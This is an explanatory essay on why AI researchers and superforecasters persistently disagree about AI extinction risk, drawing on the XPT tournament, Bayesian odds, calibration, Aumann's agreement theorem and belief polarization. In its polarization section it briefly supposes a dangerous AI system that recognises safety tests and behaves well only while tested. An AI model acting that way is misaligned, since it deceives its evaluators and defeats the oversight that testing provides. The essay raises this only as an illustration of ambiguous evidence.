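# Why experts keep disagreeing about AI risk: updating, calibration and group composition

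## The disagreement and how it is measured

Many researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale, but they disagree about how likely this is. Well-informed people give probabilities from below 1% to above 99%, and the spread has persisted through years of public argument and months of organised debate.

One measurement of the gap comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 people with outstanding forecasting records and 80 experts, by Bridget Williams's count. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median answers on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among 29 AI experts the median was 3%. Among 88 of the skilled forecasters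 it was 0.38%. (The median is the middle answer when a group's answers stand in order, so a few extreme ones barely move it.)

The gap between the experts' and the forecasters' probabilities of extinction is small in percentage points, about 2.6, but large as a ratio, about eight to one. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, discussed the choice between these measures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The ratio matters to anyone calculating expected damage, which grows by the same factor. The difference in points matters to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as 5%. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the experts said 12% and the forecasters 2.13%. That ratio is smaller than the one for extinction, but the difference in points is larger, so whether the two groups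 look closer or further apart than they do on extinction depends on the measure.

### Who disagrees

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could do great harm and how to prevent it. They often give high probabilities of such harm. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

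Other AI researchers build or study AI systems without specialising in their dangers, and their views on the risk vary. Axios quotes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, as calling such a disaster "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the probability at 10% to 20%, while warning that any such number is a gut feeling. Worry has spread beyond the specialists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But a person can favour a slowdown whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%, so support for one is a poor guide to how likely they think a disaster is.

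Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate forecasters in past tournaments. Those tournaments asked questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in a given country, and superforecasters were not chosen for their knowledge of AI. Hadshar suggests that they may be less prone to groupthink than experts, but also that there is little evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead.

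Studies often compare superforecasters with "domain experts", participants whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record. The label can cover safety researchers, other AI researchers and sometimes people from neither group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel (LEAP) whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists.

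### Credence, odds and Bayes factors

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack has a credence of 25% in rain. Odds are another way to state the same belief. They are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 25% gives odds of 1 to 3, and a credence of 50% gives even odds.

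Odds are convenient because they make the effect of evidence easy to calculate. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbours are away on holiday. That is her prior, the credence she holds before a given piece of evidence arrives, and it amounts to odds of 1 to 4. She then notices that their car has been gone all day. If they were away, she would expect this 90% of the time; if they were at home, 30% of the time. The evidence is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and this number is the Bayes factor. The rule for combining the two is

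new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of about 43%. Her husband, who had heard the neighbours complain about money, began at 2%, or odds of 1:49. He sees the same empty drive and agrees about what it means, so his odds rise to 3:49, a credence of about 6%. Both have responded correctly, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before.

In the XPT, the experts' median credence of 3% is odds of about 1 to 32, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262. Someone at the superforecasters' median would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about eight to reach the experts' median, and about 262 to reach 50%.

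### Calibration, scoring and rare events

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster says "20% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on about twenty of them, she is well calibrated at 20%. Her forecasts may still not be useful, because in a town where it rains one day in five, she could be well calibrated by saying 20% every morning without looking at the sky. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) therefore pairs calibration with resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

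The Brier score rewards both. As *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Saturday and it rains, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If she gives a 30% chance of rain on Sunday and it stays dry, her score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Her average over the two forecasts is 0.065, while a colleague who said 50% both times would average 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters score 0.081 on ForecastBench, the Institute's standing test of forecasting ability. Scores from different sets of questions do not compare well, since some sets are much harder than others.

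The method works badly for the question that divides the XPT's groups. If humanity survives to 2100, the 3% forecast will score 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast about 0.00001, a difference that is tiny compared with the errors on ordinary questions. If humanity does not survive, no one will be able to score the forecasts. More questions would help, but only in large numbers. Suppose one group gave 3% on each of a hundred independent questions, the other gave 0.38%, and none of the events happened. That result would have a probability of about 5% if the first group were right and 68% if the second were. The resulting Bayes factor of about 14 would be fairly strong evidence for the lower figure, but survival to 2100 can be observed only once.

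So a group can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and untested on rare ones. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Zou and colleagues give a wider range of roughly 5% to 95% in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022). Both XPT medians for extinction fall outside both ranges. After 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on long-run risk were close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not clearly favor either side.

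Very small probabilities have a further weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger than the result, the result is suspect. Take the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030, which was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Suppose the reasoning behind such a figure has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total is

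0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

eleven times the original figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of error. The objection has less force against the 0.38% for 2100. That number is a judgement and not the output of a calculation, and the people who gave it may already have allowed for being wrong.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Studies of AI risk cover different events, often under similar names. In the XPT, extinction meant a human population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people at the present population.

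Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen with billions of people still alive, for example under a permanent tyranny. In a 2023 follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute used a narrower definition that was easier to assign a probability to. It included extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

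Other researchers use a much lower threshold. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers, with 272 participants. The study classed an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a still lower threshold for deaths in its 2026 questions to the LEAP panel, defining a "major harm event" as one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

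| Outcome caused by AI | Threshold | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Population below 5,000 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38%, by 2100 | Hadshar |
| Existential catastrophe | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | Ord 10%, by 2120 | Hadshar |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 10% of people die within five years | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13%, by 2100 | Hadshar |
| "Catastrophic outcome" | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Above 10% within five years, for 18 of 24 types of risk | *Prioritizing risks from AI* |
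| Major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The Delphi experts saw a more than one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within five years from most types of AI risk. LEAP's experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The two forecasts are compatible because the second is for an event hundreds of times deadlier.

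The last row of the table shows that superforecasters gave the mildest outcome a higher probability than the experts did. They were not the same individuals as in 2022, but the result suggests that superforecasters do think AI could cause harm. They disagree with the experts about whether the harm would grow to the scale of mass death.

### The initial gap and its persistence

The figures of 3% and 0.38% raise two questions that are easily confused. Why did the groups begin with different credences, and why did they still hold them after months of reading each other's arguments?

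Suppose two doctors see the same patient. Before any tests, one puts the chance of a certain disease at 5% and the other at 40%, perhaps because of differences in their training or past patients. If they still say 5% and 40% after a scan, those differences alone no longer explain the disagreement. The scan may have been uninformative, with a Bayes factor close to one, or one of the doctors may have ignored it. To find out, an observer would have to know what the scan showed and how each doctor read it.

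Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the XPT materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. They consider this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions whose answers would not arrive soon enough to embarrass them. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that people will never agree on subtle questions about priors, but that science can build up evidence with Bayes factors so large that the priors stop mattering.

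A lower forecast from a later panel doesn't necessarily mean that experts changed their minds. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and four years later LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of a similar one. The two panels had different members, so the estimate could have fallen without anyone revising a forecast.

The candidate explanations fall into four kinds, and more than one may be true:

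- Participants may have failed to update, giving too little weight to arguments or events that should have moved them, which would account for a gap that persists but not for its origin.
- They may have updated rationally from different starting points, with evidence too weak to close the distance between their priors.
- Selection effects may have filled the groups with people who already disagreed, for instance because those who worry most about AI are the likeliest to make a career of studying its risks.
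- Part of the gap may lie in measurement, where people with similar beliefs give different numbers because the questions define the outcome differently or use different wording.

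## When rational people should come to agree, and when they need not

Two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose one person starts at 3% and another at 0.38%, the XPT's two medians for AI extinction, and both accept a piece of evidence with a Bayes factor of 5. The first person's odds rise from 1:32.3 to 5:32.3, a credence of 13.4%. The second person's rise from 1:262 to 5:262, a credence of 1.9%. The gap between them grows from 2.6 to 11.5 percentage points.

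The same calculation for weaker and stronger evidence gives these results:

| Bayes factor of the shared evidence | Person who starts at 3% | Person who starts at 0.38% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.61% | 0.08% | 0.5 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 13.4% | 1.9% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 75.6% | 27.6% | 48.0 |
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 79.2% | 17.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 2.2 |

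In every row the odds still differ by a factor of about eight, because both people multiplied their odds by the same number. If evidence of danger from AI built up steadily and everyone agreed on its strength, the two camps would at first seem to move apart. The gap in percentage points would return to its original size only at a Bayes factor of about 8,500. Reassuring evidence, as in the top row, would make the camps look closer even though neither had persuaded the other.

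The calculation leaves out the other person's opinion, which is also evidence. When someone who puts the probability of extinction at 3% meets a thoughtful person who puts it at 0.38%, she learns that someone who may have information she lacks finds extinction much less likely. Under some conditions, this evidence should eliminate the disagreement.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences are equal. This holds even if they have different information and never reveal any of it.

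Two people have a common prior if they would hold the same credences given the same information. They may still start with different opinions, but any difference comes from what each has seen. Common knowledge requires each person to know the other's credence, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can achieve this by stating their credences to each other.

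A small example, adapted from Aumann's, shows how two rational people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Someone draws one of four tickets, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the number is 1 or 4. Anna learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is 4. Both know what sort of information the other gets. The ticket is in fact number 1, so Anna, who knows it is 1 or 2, has a credence of 1/2. Ben, who knows it is 1, 2 or 3, has a credence of 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, because Anna knows that Ben has ruled out only 4, and Ben knows that Anna would be at 1/2 whether the number was low or high. They still disagree because Ben cannot be sure that Anna knows his credence. For all he knows, the ticket is 3, in which case Anna would know only that it is 3 or 4 and could not tell whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

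The proof assumes that Anna and Ben have a common prior, and that it is common knowledge that her credence in a claim is p and his is q. We can take all the situations compatible with their common knowledge and group them by what Anna would know in each. Her credence is p in every group, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is p. The claim's probability across all the situations is an average over the groups, so it is also p. Grouping the same situations by what Ben would know gives a probability of q. Because the prior is common, these are the same probability, so p = q.

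Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, review later work that weakens the theorem's assumptions, which makes it harder to dismiss on the grounds that real people are not ideal reasoners with perfect knowledge of each other. The two people need not know each other's exact figures, because their credences must already be equal if it is common knowledge merely that one of them is at least as worried as the other. They can have many kinds of bias, provided that each has a "rational core" that treats the rest of the mind as a source of fallible reports. They also need not be sure that the other is honest or has understood them. If each gives only a small chance to such problems, the difference between their credences must be small too.

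The allowance for small doubts matters more for AI extinction than for most questions because it limits the gap between estimates in percentage points, and 3% and 0.38% are only 2.6 points apart. A doubt of a few percent about the other side's honesty could in principle sustain that whole gap, but not the one between 0.38% and Irving's 50%.

### How long agreement takes

Two people who share a common prior but disagree can reach common knowledge of their credences by talking. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) model two such people who take turns stating their credences, each revising after hearing the other. If each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information, they agree after a finite number of steps.

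In the ticket example, Ben begins by saying 1/3. Anna already knew he would, so she stays at 1/2 and says so. If the ticket were 3, Ben's answer would have told Anna that it was not 4, and her credence would have dropped to zero. Since it did not, Ben can infer that the ticket is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2. He could have predicted from the start that Anna's credence was 1/2, but he still learns something when she repeats it after hearing his answer.

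Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting credences for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves more broadly that any finite series of stated credences could open a conversation between two perfectly rational people, unless one of them claims complete certainty, in which case the other must agree at once. So a transcript in which nobody changes their mind, such as one from the XPT, cannot by itself show that the participants were irrational.

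This is a weak defence of real forecasters, because it depends on choosing the two people's information to fit the transcript. In the 1982 paper, the two people almost always need only one step to reach the credence they would have reached by pooling everything they knew.

When two rational people share a prior, each should also expect the other's next estimate to match their own on average. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050. Alice hears this and answers 90%. She should then expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but if she could tell in advance that it would be lower than hers, she would already have a reason to lower her own. In practice, as Cowen and Hanson point out, people can usually predict whether the other person's estimate will be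 higher or lower than theirs. Someone who tells a superforecaster that they put the chance of human extinction from AI at 50% expects to hear a lower figure back.

Aaronson found that lack of time to exchange information is a smaller obstacle to agreement between honest people than he had suspected. Two people with a common prior can, with high probability, agree to within a margin ε by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much either of them knows. For a margin of ten percentage points, that is on the order of a hundred bits. Very small probabilities need a finer margin. People at 3% and 0.38% already agree to within three points, and for a margin of a tenth of a point the bound is on the order of a million bits. This is an upper bound, and many conversations would finish far sooner, but lack of time is a more plausible explanation for disagreement about extinction than for disagreement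 on a question where people stand at 30% and 70%.

Even when people come to agree on a probability, it may not be the one their combined information supports. LessWrong's review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a die in private and consider whether they rolled the same number. Both say one in six, both know that the other says it, and repeating it changes neither estimate. If one of them says "I rolled a 6", the other may know the answer at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement does bring accuracy. Roughly, each person's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. The dice example doesn't meet this condition, because either roll is useless without the other. Forecasters who share only their probabilities may therefore miss what they would have learned from sharing their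 reasons.

A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In one of Aumann's examples, two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each toss it four times in private. One sees three heads and the other sees one, so they report credences of 2/3 and 1/3 that the next toss will be heads. But one head in a single toss would also have led to 2/3, so neither can tell whether the other has made four tosses or one, and each may give more weight to their own credence. Aumann's theorem implies that they would still eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised credences. A forecaster who hears "3%" once from a stranger gets only the first step of that exchange.

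### Whether different priors are reasonable

Most of the theorem's assumptions can be loosened without much effect, but the common prior cannot. If two people would disagree even with the same information, the proof does not show that they will come to agree. So whether rational people should come to agree depends largely on whether they may have different priors.

Aumann attributes the case against different priors to the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people fed the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson describes a version that Cowen and Hanson take to its limit. Suppose an AI researcher and a superforecaster say that their priors differ. Something must have caused this; perhaps one trained in a machine-learning laboratory and the other spent years forecasting elections. Before those influences, then, they had the same prior, and what they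 now call different priors are the results of different experiences, which they ought to treat as evidence and compare. If they trace the difference back further, they may reach their genes, but then each has to ask why the genes they happened to inherit should be a better guide to AI than the other person's.

Cowen and Hanson argue that typical disagreements are dishonest, meaning that people break standards they apply to others, but they do not conclude that every difference in priors is irrational. They think most people have priors that favour themselves, in that they assume they reason better than those who disagree with them and would object to the same assumption in anyone else. In support, they cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which nearly half of the sociologists questioned expected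 to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

On the other side, the economist Stephen Morris asked in 1995 why his colleagues accepted that people have personal tastes but were reluctant to let them have personal probabilities. Bayes' rule governs how people revise their credences but not where they start. Aaronson came to a similar view after finding that lack of time and computing power could not explain disagreement. He argues that Sunday school teachers help to set five-year-olds' priors, and that the children are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions.

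Aaronson also asks what the one correct prior could be. It cannot come from human genes, since it would have to cover the possibility of being some other creature. One proposal is to give more probability to worlds that a shorter computer program could describe, but when several possibilities are about equally complex, which of them gets more probability depends on the choice of programming language. He thinks some priors are irrational, but doubts that exactly one is rational.

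This dispute matters a great deal for AI extinction because nobody has seen such an event, whereas on many other questions there is enough data to outweigh any sensible prior. A forecaster who starts from how rarely technologies have killed everyone will begin with a far lower probability than one who starts from what has happened to species that met a more capable competitor. Neither starting point looks irrational. Cowen and Hanson's argument still has some force, since each forecaster needs a better reason for trusting their starting point than that it is theirs, but it doesn't establish what probability either should move to.

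### Shared evidence in the long run

Different priors would matter less if enough evidence always brought people close to agreement, as it does when they estimate a coin's bias. Suppose one person starts with no idea of the bias and gives heads a 50% chance, while another starts as if he had already seen eight tails in a row and gives heads 10%. After ten tosses, seven of them heads, their estimates are 67% and 40%. After a thousand tosses, 700 of them heads, their estimates are 70.0% and 69.4%.

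David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart set out its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Both people must see the same growing body of evidence, and it must eventually settle every question at issue. The second person must also not assign probability zero to anything the first considers possible. The first person then assigns probability 1 to their credences converging. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the two would eventually make nearly the same predictions about the whole future course of events.

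Nielsen and Stewart doubt that rationality requires the second condition. When there are enough possibilities, such as every point on a continuous scale, a person must give some of them a probability of zero, and two people may give zero to different ones. For AI risk, the first condition is the greater obstacle. The theorem concerns unlimited evidence and gives no date by which opinions will be close. The question of extinction by 2100 will be settled by then, but forecasters now have only a few years of experience with systems much weaker than the ones they are worried about.

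More evidence may not bring people to agree if they are unsure how to interpret it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies two people who see the same endless series of signals and are almost sure what the signals mean. One example is a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme, in which radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest faulty instruments.

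In their main example, with numbers added for illustration, two analysts want to know whether a country has a weapons programme, and begin with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 that it does. Each is 99% sure that the detectors work, and leaves a 1% chance that the readings mean nothing, in which case all frequencies of positive readings are equally likely. With working detectors, the first analyst expects 69% to 71% of readings to be positive if there is a programme, and 29% to 31% if there is not. The second expects 74% to 76% if there is a programme, and 24% to 26% if there is not.

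After a very large number of readings, 70% are positive, as the first analyst expected if there was a programme. Her Bayes factor is about 5,000, and her credence rises from 1/3 to over 99.9%. The second analyst expected either 75% or 25%. A steady 70% fits neither, so he concludes that the detectors are no good and stays at 2/3. If the frequency had settled at 75%, he would have become certain and she would have stayed at 1/3. Both know all this from the start, and each is nearly sure of learning the truth and that the other will not.

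Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for any standard model in which opinions merge, some arbitrarily small doubt of this kind causes lasting disagreement. Whether a particular doubt does so depends on the shape of its probability distribution. In their central example, agreement breaks down if the probability people give to frequencies falls slowly as those frequencies become more surprising, and survives if it falls fast, as in a bell curve. They also found that opinions can move close together for a long time and then diverge.

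The two analysts do come to agree that about 70% of future readings will be positive. But Acemoglu and colleagues stress that people can agree about what they will observe without agreeing about what underlies it. Researchers who differ about AI risk could likewise come to predict the same scores for AI systems on next year's tests and still disagree about whether those scores have any bearing on extinction.

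### When the same evidence drives people apart

In the table at the start of the section, both people moved in the same direction, but people can also move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists call this belief polarization when people start with opposing views and each grows more confident, and many have treated it as plainly irrational. In a well-known 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Afterwards both groups held their original views more strongly.

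*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a case where polarization is the correct response. A patient has one of two diseases, and two doctors see a test showing high cholesterol. High cholesterol is typical of disease 1 in patients with low blood sugar, and of disease 2 in patients with high blood sugar. The doctors agree about all of this, but they have not measured the patient's blood sugar and have different hunches about it.

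Suppose that high cholesterol has an 80% chance of appearing in the two typical combinations and a 20% chance otherwise. Dr A gives disease 1 a 60% chance and is 90% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low. For her, the chance of high cholesterol is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% under disease 1 and 26% under disease 2. When the test shows high cholesterol, she has a Bayes factor of about 2.8 in favour of disease 1, and her credence in it rises to 81%. Dr B gives disease 1 a 40% chance and is 90% sure that blood sugar is high. For him, the same result has a Bayes factor of about 2.8 in favour of disease 2, and his credence in disease 1 falls to 19%. The test result widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 62.

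The same evidence can move two rational people in opposite directions when a background belief affects how the evidence bears on the question. Jern and colleagues proved that if background beliefs matter only through the hypothesis, two people who agree about how everything is related must move in the same direction. They also found that any structure that allows evidence to pull opposing opinions together also allows it to push them apart, and vice versa. The usual view had been that only the first should happen. They suggest that the death-penalty result could be rational too, if the participants thought that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. This is a possible explanation, but it does not show that the participants in 1979 reasoned that way.

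The effect can occur even when people initially agree about the claim in question. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people, one of whom gives an event a 10% chance and the other 90%. A fair coin will "match" the event if it lands heads and the event happens, or lands tails and the event does not. Both people give a match a 50% chance, because the coin is fair and a match is therefore as likely as not whatever the event's probability. Once they see the coin land heads, a match requires the event to happen, so their credences in a match move to 10% and 90%.

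Tests of AI systems could divide people in the same way. Suppose a new system behaves perfectly in every safety test. To a researcher who thinks the system cannot tell a test from real use, this is good evidence that it is safe. Another researcher may think that it can tell, and that a dangerous system would be especially careful to behave well in tests. She could treat the result as no evidence of safety, or even as slight evidence of danger. Discussing what the test results mean would then be more useful than running another test.

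Aaronson notes that a rational person's expected future credence equals her present one, so she can't expect new evidence, on balance, to make her more confident. A sceptic who expects each new paper on AI risk to make him more sceptical should already be more sceptical, or should question how he reads the papers.

### Whether a superforecaster and an AI researcher are peers

Philosophers have studied disagreements between "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view. Before comparing answers,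 each friend would have said that if they differed, the other was as likely to be right as she was. Finding that they differ gives her no reason to change that assessment in her own favour.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One person judges it correctly and arrives at 20%, while her peer misjudges it and arrives at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even though only one of them reasoned well. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion counts for something, but thinks the person who read the evidence correctly may be entitled to stay close to 20%. But people who have misread the evidence usually think they have read it correctly, so the advice to hold firm is hard to follow safely.

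The restaurant bill has one right answer, which anyone who reasons properly will reach, so disagreement is a strong sign that somebody has made a mistake. Disagreement is a weaker sign of a mistake if people can reasonably have different priors. Nielsen and Stewart argue against Christensen that when two people can disagree on the same evidence without either making a mistake, disagreement alone need not lower anyone's confidence. The case for moving towards a peer's view on AI risk is therefore only as strong as the case that the evidence points to one answer.

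If an AI researcher at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% agreed to split the difference, they would still have to decide how. Averaging the two probabilities gives 1.7%, which lowers the researcher's credence by less than half but more than quadruples the superforecaster's. Meeting halfway in odds, so that one multiplies their odds by the same factor by which the other divides theirs, gives 1.1%.

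But they are probably not peers in the required sense. The superforecaster has shown good judgement on questions that resolved within months or a few years. The researcher knows more about how AI systems work, but may have no forecasting record. Each can argue that their own strength is the one that counts here. The friends in the restaurant, by contrast, can compare how well each of them did on past bills.

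Elga thought his view gave people less reason to change their minds in disputes like this one. In his example, two people who disagree about abortion also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions. Each therefore already thinks the other gets such things wrong, and has no reason to regard her as a peer on abortion. The XPT's two camps may be in the same position if they also disagree about how fast AI will advance, or how well governments will respond to early accidents. Each camp would have to set those questions aside to judge the other's reliability, and would have little left to judge by. A record of accuracy on questions that both camps accepted as relevant would help, but neither camp has been clearly more accurate on the XPT's resolved questions.

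## How to detect a failure to update

The disagreement that remained after months of argument in the XPT does not by itself show that anyone failed to update. An observer needs some idea of how much a forecast should have changed before calling an unchanged one a mistake, and people disagree about that for AI extinction. But probability theory limits how a rational person can expect her own credences to move, and an observer can apply those limits without knowing who is right about AI.

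### Why expected credence stays the same

Suppose some piece of evidence E may or may not turn up. A person's credence in a claim H today must satisfy

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E),

where P(H | E) is her credence in H on the assumption that E is true. If E turns up she will move to P(H | E), and if it doesn't she will move to P(H | not E), so the right-hand side is the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is why her expected future credence equals her present one.

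In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to people who become more worried about AI each time they try a new system. If they expect to become more worried on balance, they should be more worried now. In his example, written when GPT-4 was new, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% because GPT-6 is years away and doesn't feel real, she is ignoring what she already expects to believe later.

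Carlsmith uses a bet to show what this mistake costs. Suppose the same person guesses in advance that seeing a scary-smart GPT-6 would leave her with only a 20% probability of catastrophe. She agrees that if such a system arrives, she will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She expects to value the ticket at $20 by then. When the system arrives, her probability is actually 50%, so she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

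He had made the error himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant systems by then at 65%. Those figures implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems were built. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that outdid people at science and strategy, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

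The argument depends on trusting one's future reaction. A man who is afraid of flying knows that his estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once he boards, but this gives him no reason to raise it beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this, but generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. A superforecaster who expects to get swept up in public alarm could stay at 0.38% without being inconsistent, unless they think the alarm would be justified.

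The rule also allows people to predict the likely direction of their next revision. Carlsmith describes a passenger in a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. One in ten waterfalls would kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead, she will see a sign only if there is no waterfall. She has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering it to zero, which averages to her current 8%. Someone who thinks that very capable AI is likely to arrive, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position and should expect to become somewhat more worried before becoming less worried.

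The forecast probability of an event by a fixed date can fall steadily as time passes without the event. If a 3% risk of extinction were spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, four uneventful years would lower it to about 2.85%. A run of small revisions in one direction is therefore weak evidence of bias.

### How far a low credence can be expected to rise

The rule on expected credence sets a limit on large increases. Suppose a person has a credence of p and gives a probability of q to reaching some higher credence c. Credences can't fall below zero, so even if every other path led to zero, her expected future credence would be at least q × c. It must also equal p, which gives

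q ≤ p / c.

The limit applies even if a person reaches c only briefly, because the rule still holds if she plans to stop revising as soon as she gets there.

A superforecaster at 0.38% should therefore give at most about a 13% chance (0.38/3) of ever reaching the XPT experts' median of 3%. Someone at 0.12% should give at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and so should give at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever going above 0.2%. (Thorstad also doubts that such estimates make much sense.) Someone at Yampolskiy's 99.99% should give at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

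Correct updating therefore predicts that a low credence will usually stay low for a long time. Suppose an observer learns that a sceptic who began at 0.38% has never reached 3%. This was certain if the sceptic ignores all evidence, and at least 87% likely if he updates correctly from a sound starting point. The Bayes factor in favour of "he ignores evidence" is therefore at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15, which is very weak evidence.

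Even on their own view of the risk, the experts had little reason to expect that shared evidence would bring the sceptics up to 3%. Evidence strong enough to move the sceptic from 0.38% to 3% has a Bayes factor of about eight, and it would move an expert at 3% who agreed about its strength to about 20%. By the same limit, that expert should give at most a 15% chance (3% divided by 20%) of ever reaching 20%.

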